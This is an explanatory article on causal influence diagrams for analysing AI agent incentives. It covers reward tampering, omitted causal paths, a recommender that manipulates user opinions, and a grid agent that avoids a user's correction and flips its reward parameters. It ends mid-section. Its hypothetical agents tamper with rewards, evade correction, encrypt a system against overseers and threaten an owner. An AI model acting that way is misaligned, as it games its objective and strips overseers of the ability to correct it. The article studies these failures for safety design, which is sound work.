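# Causal influence diagrams for comparing a designer's intended causal graph with the actual environment

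## What a causal influence diagram shows about an agent's incentives

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent a decision, the quantity that the decision-maker tries to maximise, and the facts about the world that bear on either. Its arrows show what influences what. Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people decide well. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) read every arrow as a causal claim and used the diagrams to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems. They asked which variables a system could gain by influencing, given the objective that its designers train it to maximise.

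The question matters in AI safety because engineers often specify a task with a reward, a number that the system receives and learns to maximise, and some process in the world has to compute that number. A system that can influence the process may be able to raise its reward without doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this reward tampering and uses causal influence diagrams to work out when a system would gain from it. More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same notation to formalise a different problem, getting an AI system to report what it knows.

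### Agents, rewards and Markov decision processes

In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions to maximise an objective. In reinforcement learning, the objective is the total reward the agent collects over a run of many steps. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each possible observation to an action, or to a probability for each available action.

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At time step $t$, the environment is in a state $S_t$ and the agent takes an action $A_t$. The transition function $T(S_{t+1}=s' \mid S_t=s, A_t=a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the present state is $s$ and the action is $a$. The next state depends only on the present state and action (the Markov property), and the transition probabilities do not change over time. A reward function assigns a reward $R_t$ to each state. A standard agent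 maximises the expected sum of these rewards.

The running example in the reward tampering paper is a small grid with an agent, some rocks, a diamond and a goal area. The agent pushes an object by walking into it from the neighbouring cell. The state is the position of everything on the grid, an action is a step in some direction, and the transition function encodes the pushing. The reward is

$$R_t = \#\text{diamonds in goal area} - \#\text{rocks in goal area},$$

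so the agent does best by getting the diamond into the goal area early and keeping the rocks out.

### Nodes, arrows and information links

A causal influence diagram has three types of node. Square decision nodes represent the agent's choices, diamond utility nodes represent the quantities whose sum the agent maximises, and round chance nodes represent all other variables. A solid arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. A dotted arrow into a decision node, called an information link, shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows may not form a loop.

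A causal arrow from one variable to another means that intervening on the first can change the second. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an example from Judea Pearl, whose work on causal graphs underlies these diagrams. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm can prompt a call from the security company. Setting off the alarm by hand makes the call more likely but does not cause a burglary. Influence flows only in the direction of the arrow, although information can flow both ways, since a ringing alarm is evidence of a burglar.

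The same paper has a simple diagram with all three node types. A machine learning system recommends a daily calorie intake (decision) to maximise the user's fitness (utility). Fitness depends on calorie intake and on the user's physical activity, a chance node. The system cannot measure physical activity, but it has a fitness tracker's step count, which physical activity influences. The diagram therefore has an information link to the decision from step count but not from physical activity.

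In such a model, the agent chooses only its policy $\pi(A \mid \mathbf{Pa}_A)$, which specifies how the decision $A$ depends on its parents $\mathbf{Pa}_A$, the nodes with arrows into it. The policy can use no other information. The environment fixes how each chance and utility node depends on its own parents.

In a diagram of a Markov decision process with three time steps, the states form a chain, $S_1 \to S_2 \to S_3$. Each action has an arrow into the next state, and each state has an arrow into its own reward, which is a utility node. An information link runs from each state to the action taken there. If the agent does not know the reward function, Everitt and colleagues add a chance node for the function's parameters, with arrows into every reward and no information link to any action. Later actions then also get information links from past states, actions and rewards, because these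 give evidence about the hidden parameters.

The arrows need to be causal because a diagram that only matches the statistics can misrepresent the agent's incentives. Suppose that a variable $X$ always copies the decision $D$, and that the utility $U$ depends on $X$. Replacing the arrow $X \to U$ with $D \to U$ would give exactly the same joint probabilities under every policy. But the new diagram would be wrong about incentives, since the agent obtains its utility through $X$. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two diagrams that weaker notions of causality from the older literature treat as equally good.

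### Functions, noise and interventions

An arrow means that one variable may influence another, but it does not specify the size or sign of the effect. A structural causal influence model adds this information by giving every chance and utility node a function that computes the node's value from its parents and its own noise term. The noise terms are random, independent of one another, and represent whatever the diagram leaves out. They are the only source of randomness, so once the noise terms and the policy are fixed, every variable has one definite value. The decision node also has a noise term, so that a policy can randomise, but it has no function until the agent supplies a policy. The model is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, \mathbf{F}, P\rangle$, where $\mathcal{G}$ is the diagram, $\mathcal{E}$ the noise terms, $\mathbf{F}$ the functions and $P$ the probability distribution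 over the noise.

An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(X=x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$, so $X$ no longer depends on its parents. All other functions and noise terms stay the same. Only $X$ and variables downstream of it can change. The symbol $W_x$ denotes the value of a variable $W$ under this intervention.

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a content recommender, an algorithm that selects posts for a user to maximise clicks. Its designers want it to match posts to the user's interests, but not to use polarising material to change the user's opinions and make their clicks more predictable. The posts $D$ influence the user's opinions $O$, and the clicks $U$ depend on both.

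Suppose, for example, that the algorithm chooses between a calm post ($D=0$) and an inflammatory one ($D=1$). The user arrives calm and becomes agitated exactly when the post is inflammatory, so $O=D$. The number of clicks is $U = 1 + 2O - D$. Agitation adds two clicks, but the inflammatory post itself puts the user off, which reduces clicks by one. All noise terms are zero. The calm post brings one click and the inflammatory post brings two, so the optimal policy shows the inflammatory post.

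A nested counterfactual can isolate how much of that result comes from the algorithm's effect on the user's opinion. An ordinary intervention on $D$ cannot do this because it changes the post and the opinion together. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an example in which moving a lecture online affects attendance, which affects test results. One can ask what the test results would be if the lecture kept its actual format but attendance were what it would have been online. For the recommender, the corresponding quantity is $U_{O_d}$, the number of clicks if the policy still selects the post but the user's opinion is the one that post $d$ would have produced. For $d=0$, the opinion is calm and the post is still inflammatory, so $U_{O_0} = 1 + 0 - 1 = 0$.

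### The instrumental control incentive

Definition 17 of *Agent Incentives* turns this comparison into a general concept. Take a model with a single decision $D$, and a decision context $\mathbf{pa}^D$. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ in that context if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,] \;\neq\; 0.$$

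The symbols have the following meanings.

- $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy, one whose expected utility no other policy exceeds.
- $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is a particular set of values for the variables that have information links into $D$, in other words what the agent sees when it decides.
- $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of all the utility nodes.
- $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would take if the decision were $d$.
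- $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the total utility if $X$ takes that value while the decision itself remains the one that $\pi^*$ selects.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\cdot \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,]$ is the average over the noise terms, given the policy and the context.

The definition leaves the choice of $d$ implicit. Carey and colleagues' earlier version of the concept explicitly requires some context of positive probability and some alternative decision $d$ for which the expected difference is not zero. In the example with invented numbers, the alternative is the calm post, $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is 0 and $\mathcal{U}$ is 2. The difference is $-2$, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

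*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains instrumental control incentives without a formula. Suppose the agent has two copies of its decision, one that influences the world only through $X$ and one that influences it in every other way. If the first copy affects the agent's utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$.

An instrumental control incentive on a variable requires both that the agent would benefit from changing the variable, which decision analysts call value of control, and that the agent's decision can influence it. A chess program would gain if its opponent resigned at once, but it may have no move that brings this about. An agent can also have a large effect on a variable $X$ without having an instrumental control incentive on it. Even if every optimal policy changes $X$ in the same way, the difference in the formula is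 zero when $X$ has no influence on utility.

### Reading the incentive off the graph

To evaluate the formula one needs the functions and the noise distribution, and a designer rarely has them. Theorem 18 of *Agent Incentives* shows how far the arrows alone will go. A diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if at least one model with that diagram has one. According to the theorem, a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision $D$ through $X$ to a utility node $U$:

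$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

A dashed arrow here stands for a chain of arrows that all point the same way. The chain may have length zero, so a utility node downstream of the decision itself satisfies the condition.

An incentive requires a directed path from $D$ to $X$ and another from $X$ to a utility node. If the first is missing, the decision cannot change $X$, so $X_d$ equals $X$ whatever $d$ is, and replacing $X$ with $X_d$ alters nothing. If the second is missing, $X$ may change, but this does not affect any utility node. Either way $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}=\mathcal{U}$ for every setting of the noise, so the expected difference is zero. The argument uses no facts about the functions, so it holds for every model that fits the diagram and for any policy, optimal or not.

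When a diagram has a path from $D$ through $X$ to $U$, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which the incentive exists. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are zero. The decision is 0 or 1 and utility equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets utility 1. If $X$ instead took the value that decision 0 would have given it, utility would be 0. Other models with the same arrows may lack the incentive, so a path shows only that an incentive is possible.

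The theorem covers diagrams with one decision, whereas a Markov decision process has a decision at every step. One can treat the choice of the whole policy as a single decision, but then one no longer knows which action an incentive belongs to. Or one can hold the policy fixed at all steps but one, which Everitt and colleagues concede is not always appropriate, since policies adapt. The reward tampering paper uses a simpler condition that also applies to many steps. Influencing $X$ can be a means to reward only if $X$ is on a directed path from a decision node to a reward node. For observations, the paper adds that if every path from a node to the rewards passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that node is to make it more informative about something else.

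### The recommender and its redesign

The full diagram of the content recommender has two more nodes than the sketch above. The user has original opinions before seeing any posts, and the algorithm has a model of those opinions, which it consults through an information link when it selects posts. The posts and the original opinions together produce the influenced opinions. The path that matters is

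posts → influenced opinions → clicks.

Influenced opinions lie on the path from the algorithm's choice of posts to the user's clicks, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on them. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the algorithm might exploit this by showing posts that stir up strong emotion, which would raise the click rate if more emotional users' clicks are easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the algorithm can't alter them because they precede the posts.

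Carey and colleagues point out that the algorithm has an incentive to influence users' opinions only if posts influence opinions and opinions influence the objective. Designers can do little about the first link, but the second depends on what they choose to reward. Carey and colleagues' redesign rewards the algorithm for clicks predicted from the posts and from a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The new utility node has no arrow from the influenced opinions, which removes the second link.

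| Variable | Can the posts influence it? | Does it influence actual clicks? | Does it influence predicted clicks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | no | yes | yes |
| Model of original opinions | no | yes | yes |
| Influenced opinions | yes | yes | no |

For the algorithm to have an incentive to influence a variable, that variable must have a "yes" in both the first column and the column for the objective in use. Influenced opinions meet this condition when the objective is actual clicks, but not when it is predicted clicks. Predicted clicks depend on the posts, so the algorithm still has an incentive to show what the user would like to see. Its posts still influence the user's opinions, but that influence doesn't increase predicted clicks.

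In the invented example, predicted clicks are $1 + 2M - D$, where $M$ is the model's estimate of the user's original opinion. For a user who arrives calm, $M=0$, so the prediction is one click for the calm post ($D=0$) and none for the inflammatory one ($D=1$). The optimal policy therefore switches to the calm post.

This analysis holds only if the predictor estimates whether the *original* user would click, without the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. The arrows do not guarantee this. Suppose that engineers train the predictor on logs from a period when the platform showed both inflammatory and calm posts. Users who received inflammatory posts became agitated and clicked twice on average, while the others clicked once. A predictor that reproduces those averages scores the inflammatory post at 2 and the calm post at 1. The algorithm that maximises predicted clicks then shows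 the inflammatory post again, even though the current user's influenced opinions still have no arrow into the objective.

*Agent Incentives* proposes training the predictor on how many clicks each post would receive if the platform offered it individually. Carey and colleagues mention two similar options: a prediction model that treats posts as independent, and one that learns from showing each user a single post. They also caution that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it, because an incentive on the proxy can lead to the same decisions.

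## Comparing the diagram a designer assumes with the one the environment has

A diagram can rule out an incentive in an environment only if it matches that environment's causal structure. Designers who choose a reward rely on some idea of that structure, even if they never draw it. For example, when they reward an agent for the number of diamonds in a goal area, they assume that the agent can raise the count only by moving diamonds and rocks, not by changing the program that counts the diamonds.

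The *intended diagram* is the causal graph a designer assumes when choosing a reward. The *actual diagram* is the causal graph of the environment in which the agent trains or operates. An *omitted path* is a directed path from an action to the reward that is in the actual diagram but not in the intended one. An agent that uses an omitted path still maximises the reward its designer chose, but in a way the designer did not account for.

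### An invented example: the cleaning robot

Suppose a program checks the picture from a cleaning robot's camera and gives the robot a reward of 1 if the picture shows a clean room. Tidying carries a penalty of 0.2 for the energy it uses. The robot could also put tape over its lens, which carries no penalty.

The designer assumes that the picture depends only on the room:

action → room → picture → reward.

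Another arrow goes directly from the action to the reward and represents the energy penalty. On these assumptions, taping over the lens leaves the room dirty and gives a reward of 0, while tidying gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The designer therefore expects the robot to tidy.

In fact, a taped lens produces a blank picture, and the program counts any picture without visible dirt as clean. The actual diagram has a second route:

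action → lens → picture → reward.

| Action | State of the room | Reward the designer expects | Reward the robot gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the room | clean | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tape over the lens | dirty | 0 | 1 |

The definition of an instrumental control incentive shows how much difference the second route makes. Let $C=1$ if the room is clean, $L=1$ if the lens has tape on it, and $P=1$ if the program counts the picture as clean. Each variable is 0 otherwise. The designer assumes that $P=C$, but the true function is $P=\max(C,L)$.

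In the designer's model, the robot tidies and gets 0.8. If it tidied but the room were as dirty as taping would have left it, it would get −0.2, so it has an incentive to control the state of the room. In the actual environment, the robot tapes over the lens and gets 1. If it taped over the lens but the lens were as clear as tidying would have left it, it would get 0, so it has an incentive to control the lens. If the room were instead as clean as tidying would have made it, the robot would still get 1, so it has no incentive to control the state of the room, even though the diagram still includes the path through the room.

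An omitted path does not always change the best action. If taping carried a penalty of 0.3, its net reward would be only 0.7 and the robot would tidy instead. Comparing the diagrams would reveal the path through the lens in either case.

### What the published diagrams show

In the reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues draw the actual diagram but state the designer's assumptions in words. The user assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that conditions hold under which the implemented reward function will come to match the intended one. Typically, these include that the agent does not tamper with the function's source code or with the feedback that trains it. A side-by-side comparison of the intended and actual diagrams is therefore a reconstruction of their argument.

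The closest the paper comes to a pair is its diagram of a standard Markov decision process and its diagram of a process with a modifiable reward function. In the standard process, an action can influence the next reward only through the next state, along the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. The second diagram adds the parameters $\Theta^R_t$ of the implemented reward function at each time step, so that the reward is

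$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta^R_t).$$

The next parameters depend on the present parameters, the intended reward function, the state and the action. This creates the path $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$. Everitt and colleagues want the agent to earn reward through the states instead, because the user cares about the states and rarely about the parameters.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) makes the contrast more explicit. The standard process treats the reward parameter as unchanging. The paper redraws the process with a separate parameter for each time step, because a modifiable physical system computes the reward.

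They also point out that one can regard the new diagram as a standard decision process whose state has been split into two nodes. If the state $S_2$ includes the reward program, reprogramming the reward is another way to influence $S_2$. The path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ then covers both honest work and tampering, so the two diagrams would look identical. For the comparison to work, both diagrams must therefore have the same variables and represent the parts of the reward process separately from the rest of the world.

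### The comparison step by step

The procedure below builds on a node-by-node method from *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), a technical report that preceded the reward tampering paper.

1. **List every part of the reward process.** One can start from the number that the agent receives and work backwards through the memory that stores it, the program that computes it, the program's inputs and the sensors that supply them. If people provide feedback or update the program, they belong on the list too. So do parts of the agent's own software, if its actions can affect the computer it runs on.
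2. **Ask what can influence each part.** The frameworks paper gives a test: there should be a directed path from $X$ to $Y$ if and only if an outside intervention that changes $X$ could affect $Y$.
3. **Draw both diagrams with the same variables.** The intended diagram contains only the influences that the designer relied on when choosing the reward. The actual diagram contains every influence found in the previous step.
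4. **Mark the paths from an action to the reward that are only in the actual diagram.**
5. **Ask whether the designer wants the agent to earn reward along each marked path.**

For the cleaning robot, the list includes the reward program, the picture, the lens and the room. The robot's arm can reach the lens, so the actual diagram needs an arrow from the action to the lens. That arrow creates the path missing from the designer's diagram, and the designer does not want the robot to earn reward through it.

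The last question is necessary because the designer may welcome some of the omitted paths. Suppose the robot discovers that closing a window keeps dust out. The intended diagram may not include the path from the action through the window to the room, but the designer would be glad for the robot to use it.

The search can leave out any variable that has no directed path to the reward, but the others are worth including even if the designer believes that the agent cannot influence them. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues point out that if the diagram is only an approximation, an agent may find a way to influence variables that are not downstream of any of its decisions. They cite a bug in a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. In principle, an agent could use it to rewrite its reward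 function without finishing the game.

### Three ways to leave out a path

The designer of the cleaning robot could have missed the path through the lens in any of three ways.

The designer's diagram may have all the variables but be missing an arrow. For example, the designer may include the lens as a variable, knowing that dust can settle on it, but forget that the robot can reach it, and so leave out the arrow from the action to the lens.

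The frameworks paper illustrates this with two diagrams of a question-answering system that receives a reward if its answer matches the state of the world. In the diagram for ordinary supervised learning, the answer does not influence the world, because the correct labels come from an independent source. The second diagram has the same variables plus an arrow from the answer to the state of the world. For example, the system might predict that a company's stock will be worthless in a week. If investors trust the system, the prediction may bankrupt the company and so earn full reward.

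Whether the missing arrow creates an incentive depends on how the system learns. If it learned from independently generated labels, Everitt and colleagues expect it to keep acting as if its answers had no influence, even if investors later trade on them. The danger arises when the training labels come from a world that has already reacted to the predictions. A designer therefore has to draw the environment that generates the training rewards as well as the one in which people use the system.

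The designer's diagram may leave out the observation that links the state of the world to the reward. Everitt and Hutter note that mathematical models of reinforcement learning commonly make the reward a function of the state itself. In practice, the reward always depends on some observation of the state, and something may corrupt that observation.

Leaving out a variable is not always a mistake. If the room were the only thing that influenced the picture, action → room → reward would be a correct, shorter version of action → room → picture → reward. But the picture also depends on the lens, which the robot can influence. If the designer left out both the picture and the lens, the arrow from the action to the reward would have to represent the effect of taping as well as the energy cost.

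Sometimes no arrow can make up for a missing variable. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an alarm that prompts calls from both a security company and a neighbour. If the diagram omits the alarm, the two calls are still correlated, but neither causes the other, so an arrow between them would be wrong. They recommend merging variables instead of deleting them. For example, one can combine the alarm with an earthquake that may set it off and keep all the arrows into and out of the pair. Merging preserves the causal structure but can hide tampering if the merged variable contains part of the reward process.

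A designer may leave a variable out of the diagram by treating it as a constant. For example, the designer may assume that the lens is clear when writing down how the room determines the picture. The lens then affects the calculation but has no node, because it is assumed never to change. The reward parameter in the standard decision process lacks a node for the same reason.

A constant can also be a function. In an ordinary causal graph, a fixed rule determines whether a burglar or an earthquake sets off the alarm. If someone could rewire the alarm, the graph would need a node for the rule, with an arrow into the alarm. Everitt and Hutter use such function nodes for any relationship that the agent might modify, including the reward function.

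Each kind of omission calls for a different check. The designer can find missing arrows by checking each pair of variables in the diagram. This is manageable for a small diagram, since six variables in a fixed causal order allow at most 15 arrows. The designer can find false constants by asking where each fixed quantity in the reward formula is stored and what could change it. A missing variable is harder to find because it appears in neither the diagram nor the formula, so the designer has to trace the physical process that produces the reward.

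### Omitted arrows and superfluous arrows

A diagram can conceal an incentive if it leaves out an arrow, and it can raise a false alarm if it includes one that the environment lacks. Suppose the cleaning robot's lens sits behind glass that the robot cannot reach or cover, but the designer still draws an arrow from the action to the lens. The diagram then has a path that the robot cannot use, and the designer may spend money protecting a lens that was already safe.

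An extra arrow is a safer mistake than a missing one. An extra arrow only allows for an influence, so the real environment still fits the diagram, and any incentive the diagram rules out is absent. If an arrow is missing, the real environment may not fit the diagram, and an incentive the diagram rules out may be present. A cautious designer who is unsure whether an influence exists should therefore include it in the actual diagram.

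Extra arrows in the intended diagram are not safe in the same way. If a designer never considered that the robot could reach the lens, but someone later draws that influence into the intended diagram, the path through the lens will be in both diagrams and the comparison won't mark it.

Correct arrows can also lead to false alarms, because a path shows only that an incentive is possible. If taping carried a penalty of 0.3, for example, the robot could influence the lens but would have no incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues list such overestimates among the limitations of their approach. They cite a related result by Christopher Meek, that variables which a causal graph allows to be dependent are dependent under almost all probability distributions. They think a similar result probably holds for incentives, but do not prove it.

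Each false alarm takes the designer some effort, so drawing every conceivable arrow is impractical. Everitt and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for several possible structures when the true one is uncertain. If a variable lies on no path from an action to the reward in any of them, the designer does not need to settle which structure is right.

### How the 2018 report located misalignment

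Everitt and Hutter set out to find every point at which a reinforcement learning agent's goals could come apart from those of its designer. They define misalignment as the expected gap

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\,|\dot u - \tilde u|\,\big],$$

where $\tilde u$ is the agent's utility function, $\dot u$ is the human's, and the average is over what happens in the true environment $\mu$ when the agent follows its policy. After putting both utility functions on a common scale, they prove that the agent's expected value to the human is at least its expected utility by its own measure minus the misalignment. An agent that scores well by its own measure therefore also serves the human well if the gap is small.

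To locate the sources of the gap, the report has one causal graph for each of three ways of providing reward. In each graph, a green arrow from the action to the state of the world marks the intended influence, and red arrows mark unintended ones. Removing the red arrows leaves roughly the intended diagram, so each graph is close to an overlay of the two diagrams.

| Source of reward | What the agent may influence in unintended ways | Hypothetical example from the report |
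|---|---|---|
| A fixed program | the reward function, the reward signal, the observations | A system administrator program finds the variable in memory that holds its reward, and increases it |
| A person | the person, the person's observations, the reward signal | A household robot threatens to break its owner's vinyl records unless it gets the maximum reward |
| A model that keeps learning from human data | all of the above, with the learned model in place of the fixed function, and the training data | An AI that manages a city submits feedback approving its own actions |

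The system administrator example shows why the arrows matter. The designers carefully crafted a reward function that accounted for both the computer system's performance and its integrity. The program increases its reward by bypassing the function and changing its output directly, so a better reward function would not have removed the incentive. The program then encrypts the system with a secret key to prevent anyone from reducing the reward.

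The equations behind the graphs give each red arrow a precise meaning. For the reward signal $r_t$, the equation is

$$r_t = C^r_{s_t a_t}\big(\tilde R_t(ao_{1:t})\big),$$

where $\tilde R_t$ is the reward function and $ao_{1:t}$ is the history of actions and observations. The corruption function $C^r_{s_t a_t}$ depends on the current state and action, and determines what happens to the reward on its way to the agent. In normal operation it changes nothing. If it changed nothing in *every* state and for *every* action, the action could not influence the reward signal in this way, and the red arrow would disappear. The designer's mistake is to assume that what holds in normal operation holds everywhere.

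The full versions of the graphs use dashed arrows for unintended influences, to show that the agent does not fully know these causal relationships. Everitt and Hutter note that the exact relationships are typically unknown, since known ones are easy to prevent. The graphs are therefore more useful for showing where to look for unintended influences than for predicting what the agent will do with them.

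For each node, Everitt and Hutter ask whether the agent could modify a function or signal, and whether the function could be wrong or the signal misleading to begin with. Only the first question concerns arrows. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a trained agent went round in a small circle collecting points from the same targets instead of finishing the race. They attribute this to a misspecified reward function, not to corruption of it. They also describe a hypothetical vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for not seeing dirt, so it points its sensors at the clean parts of a room. The robot has not modified its sensors, and the designer presumably wanted it to be able to turn them, so looking for omitted paths would miss this problem as well as the one in CoastRunners.

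The 2018 report uses ordinary causal graphs, without special nodes for decisions and utilities. Everitt and colleagues later explained that drawing conclusions about incentives from these graphs therefore required formal theorems. Under one such theorem, any history with the maximum reward at every step is optimal for a standard agent, whatever corruption produced it.

### Comparing proposals for safe AI

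The 2019 frameworks paper used causal influence diagrams to compare proposals for building safe artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that exceed human performance on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Many of these proposals use different vocabularies and assumptions. Drawing them in one notation shows how they differ in what they allow the agent to influence.

Two of the proposals, for example, aim to make an agent learn what a person wants. In reward modelling, the person gives feedback $D_i$ on the agent's behaviour up to step $i$, and a model trained on earlier feedback computes the reward:

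$$R_i = M(S_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1}).$$

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent and the person act in the same environment. The agent infers the person's preferences from their actions, but the reward depends directly on those preferences and the state of the world. Everitt and colleagues identify this as a key difference from reward modelling, where feedback lies between the person's preferences and the reward.

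In reward modelling, the feedback also depends on the agent's earlier actions, so there is a path from those actions through the feedback to later rewards. This path belongs in the designer's diagram, since people cannot judge an agent's behaviour unless the behaviour influences their feedback. But an agent could increase its later rewards through this path either by doing good work or by misleading the person who judges it. The arrows are the same in both cases, so comparing the diagrams will not reveal the problem.

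In the reward tampering paper's formal model, Everitt and colleagues represent the designer's conditions as a set of permitted combinations of states and actions, not as missing arrows. The agent may then influence its reward function by, for instance, going to a user who corrects the function, but it violates the conditions if it changes the function itself.

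## Tampering with the reward function and with the feedback that trains it

A reward function often changes while the agent is running. For example, an engineer corrects a mistake in the code, or users rate the agent's behaviour and a learned reward model adjusts to their ratings. Designers want such changes because the first version of a reward function is often wrong. But if people can change the function, the agent may be able to change it too, or to influence the people who do.

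### The model

The process with a modifiable reward function, introduced above, has parameters $\Theta^R_t$ for the function in force at time $t$. Everitt and colleagues write $\Theta^R_*$ for the parameters that match the designer's task. Each state therefore has two rewards:

$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta^R_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta^R_*).$$

The first is the observed reward, which the agent receives, and the second is the intended reward, which it does not. Both are computed from the same state, so they can differ only if their parameters differ.

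A probability distribution describes how the parameters change from one step to the next:

$$P(\Theta^R_{t+1} \mid \Theta^R_t, \Theta^R_*, S_t, A_t).$$

The next reward parameters depend on the current ones because a reward function usually stays the same until something changes it. They also depend on the intended parameters, because a user who corrects the function has the intended task in mind, and on the state and action, because the agent can trigger a change by where it is or what it does. The distribution over the next parameters therefore covers both the user's corrections and the agent's interference.

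A standard reinforcement learning agent picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R_i \,\Big|\, s_t, \pi\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the current state and $m$ is the last time step. This is a forecast of the rewards that the agent will receive. Each of them equals $R(S_i;\Theta^R_i)$, so the agent can raise it either by reaching a state that the function scores highly or by changing the function so that it scores the state more highly.

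The designer wants the agent to earn reward through the states, for example along the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. The omitted path is $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$. It continues through $\Theta^R_3$ to $R_3$ and beyond, because altered parameters stay altered until something changes them again. Tampering once can therefore raise every later reward.

The timing in this model also explains why a penalty for tampering is a weak defence. Suppose the designer writes into the reward function that any state with altered parameters scores −100. The action $A_1$ produces both $S_2$ and $\Theta^R_2$, and the first reward after it is $R(S_2;\Theta^R_2)$. The new function computes that reward and need not contain the penalty. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about reward functions that take the agent's whole history into account. The original function can at most penalise the steps that lead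 up to its replacement, not anything the agent does afterwards.

### Rocks, diamonds and two parameters

To illustrate the model, Everitt and colleagues extend their grid of rocks and diamonds. The grid now also has a tile for a user and tiles for two reward parameters, one for rocks and one for diamonds. The observed reward is

$$R_t = \Theta^R_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\#\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^R_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\#\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

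Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and its sign flips when the agent stands on its tile. Both parameters start with the wrong sign, so the function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. When the agent visits the user, the parameters are set to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. Suppose the agent has set both parameters to +1 and pushed all three objects into the goal area. The observed reward is $1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 2 = 3$ at each step, whereas the intended reward is $1\cdot 1 + (-1)\cdot 2 = -1$.

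The table shows the best the agent can do at each step under every parameter setting, once it has had time to arrange the objects.

| Rock parameter | Diamond parameter | How the agent gets there | Best contents of the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | Avoids the user and both parameters | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | Visits the user | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
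| +1 | +1 | Flips the diamond parameter, or visits the user and then flips the rock parameter | All three objects | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | Flips the rock parameter | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The user's correction cuts the highest observed reward from 2 to 1. An agent that can foresee this gets more reward by avoiding the user. It gets the most by setting both parameters to +1. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal standard agent will do this and then collect both rocks and diamonds.

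The correction does not prevent this. An agent that has visited the user can still walk to the rock parameter and flip it back. It can even move the diamond to the goal area first. At that point it cannot raise its reward any further by moving objects, and the reward equation has no penalty for walking. It can then spend the rest of the episode flipping the rock parameter and fetching the rocks, which increases its reward if enough steps remain.

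With $d$ diamonds and $r$ rocks, the corrected function gives at most $d$ per step, while the function with both parameters at +1 gives $d+r$. Tampering raises the agent's reward by $r$ per step and lowers the intended reward by the same amount, from $d$ to $d-r$.

### Which influences count as tampering

The agent in this grid is supposed to influence its reward function (RF) by visiting the user. Everitt and colleagues separate permitted influences from forbidden ones using the conditions the designer assumes, which they call the intended-RF conditions. In this grid, the designer assumes that the agent does not walk around the user and does not visit the parameter tiles.

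Only the second case fits neatly with the idea of an omitted path. If the designer never realised that the agent could reach the tiles, the intended diagram lacks an arrow that the actual diagram has. In the first case, the designer knows that the agent's route determines whether the user gets to correct the function, so both diagrams include that influence. The designer wrongly expects the agent to take the route past the user.

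An agent can therefore tamper by leaving the parameters as they are. Suppose that the parameter tiles are out of reach and the agent can only choose whether to pass the user or go around. It goes around, collects two rocks and gets 2 per step. To test for an instrumental control incentive, we compare this with what the agent would get if it still collected the rocks but had the parameters that would have resulted from passing the user, which is −2. The difference is −4, so the agent has an incentive to control the parameters, although they never change.

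What counts as tampering also depends on which part of the environment the designer regards as the reward function. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a version of the same grid that borrows its mechanics from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which words on the board describe some of the rules and the player can change those rules by pushing the words. Changing the rules is a proper way to play that game, but an agent that pushes the reward word in the grid is tampering, because its designer wanted diamonds and meant the word to describe the task.

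In an earlier draft of the reward tampering paper, from August 2019, whether a change counts as tampering depends on what initiated it and whom it benefits. The rock parameter might go from +1 to −1 because the user corrected it or because the agent accidentally stepped on the tile. Only the history of the change can distinguish a correction from an accident or from tampering, so the model needs conditions on states and actions as well as a record of the parameters.

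### Claim 1 and its exception

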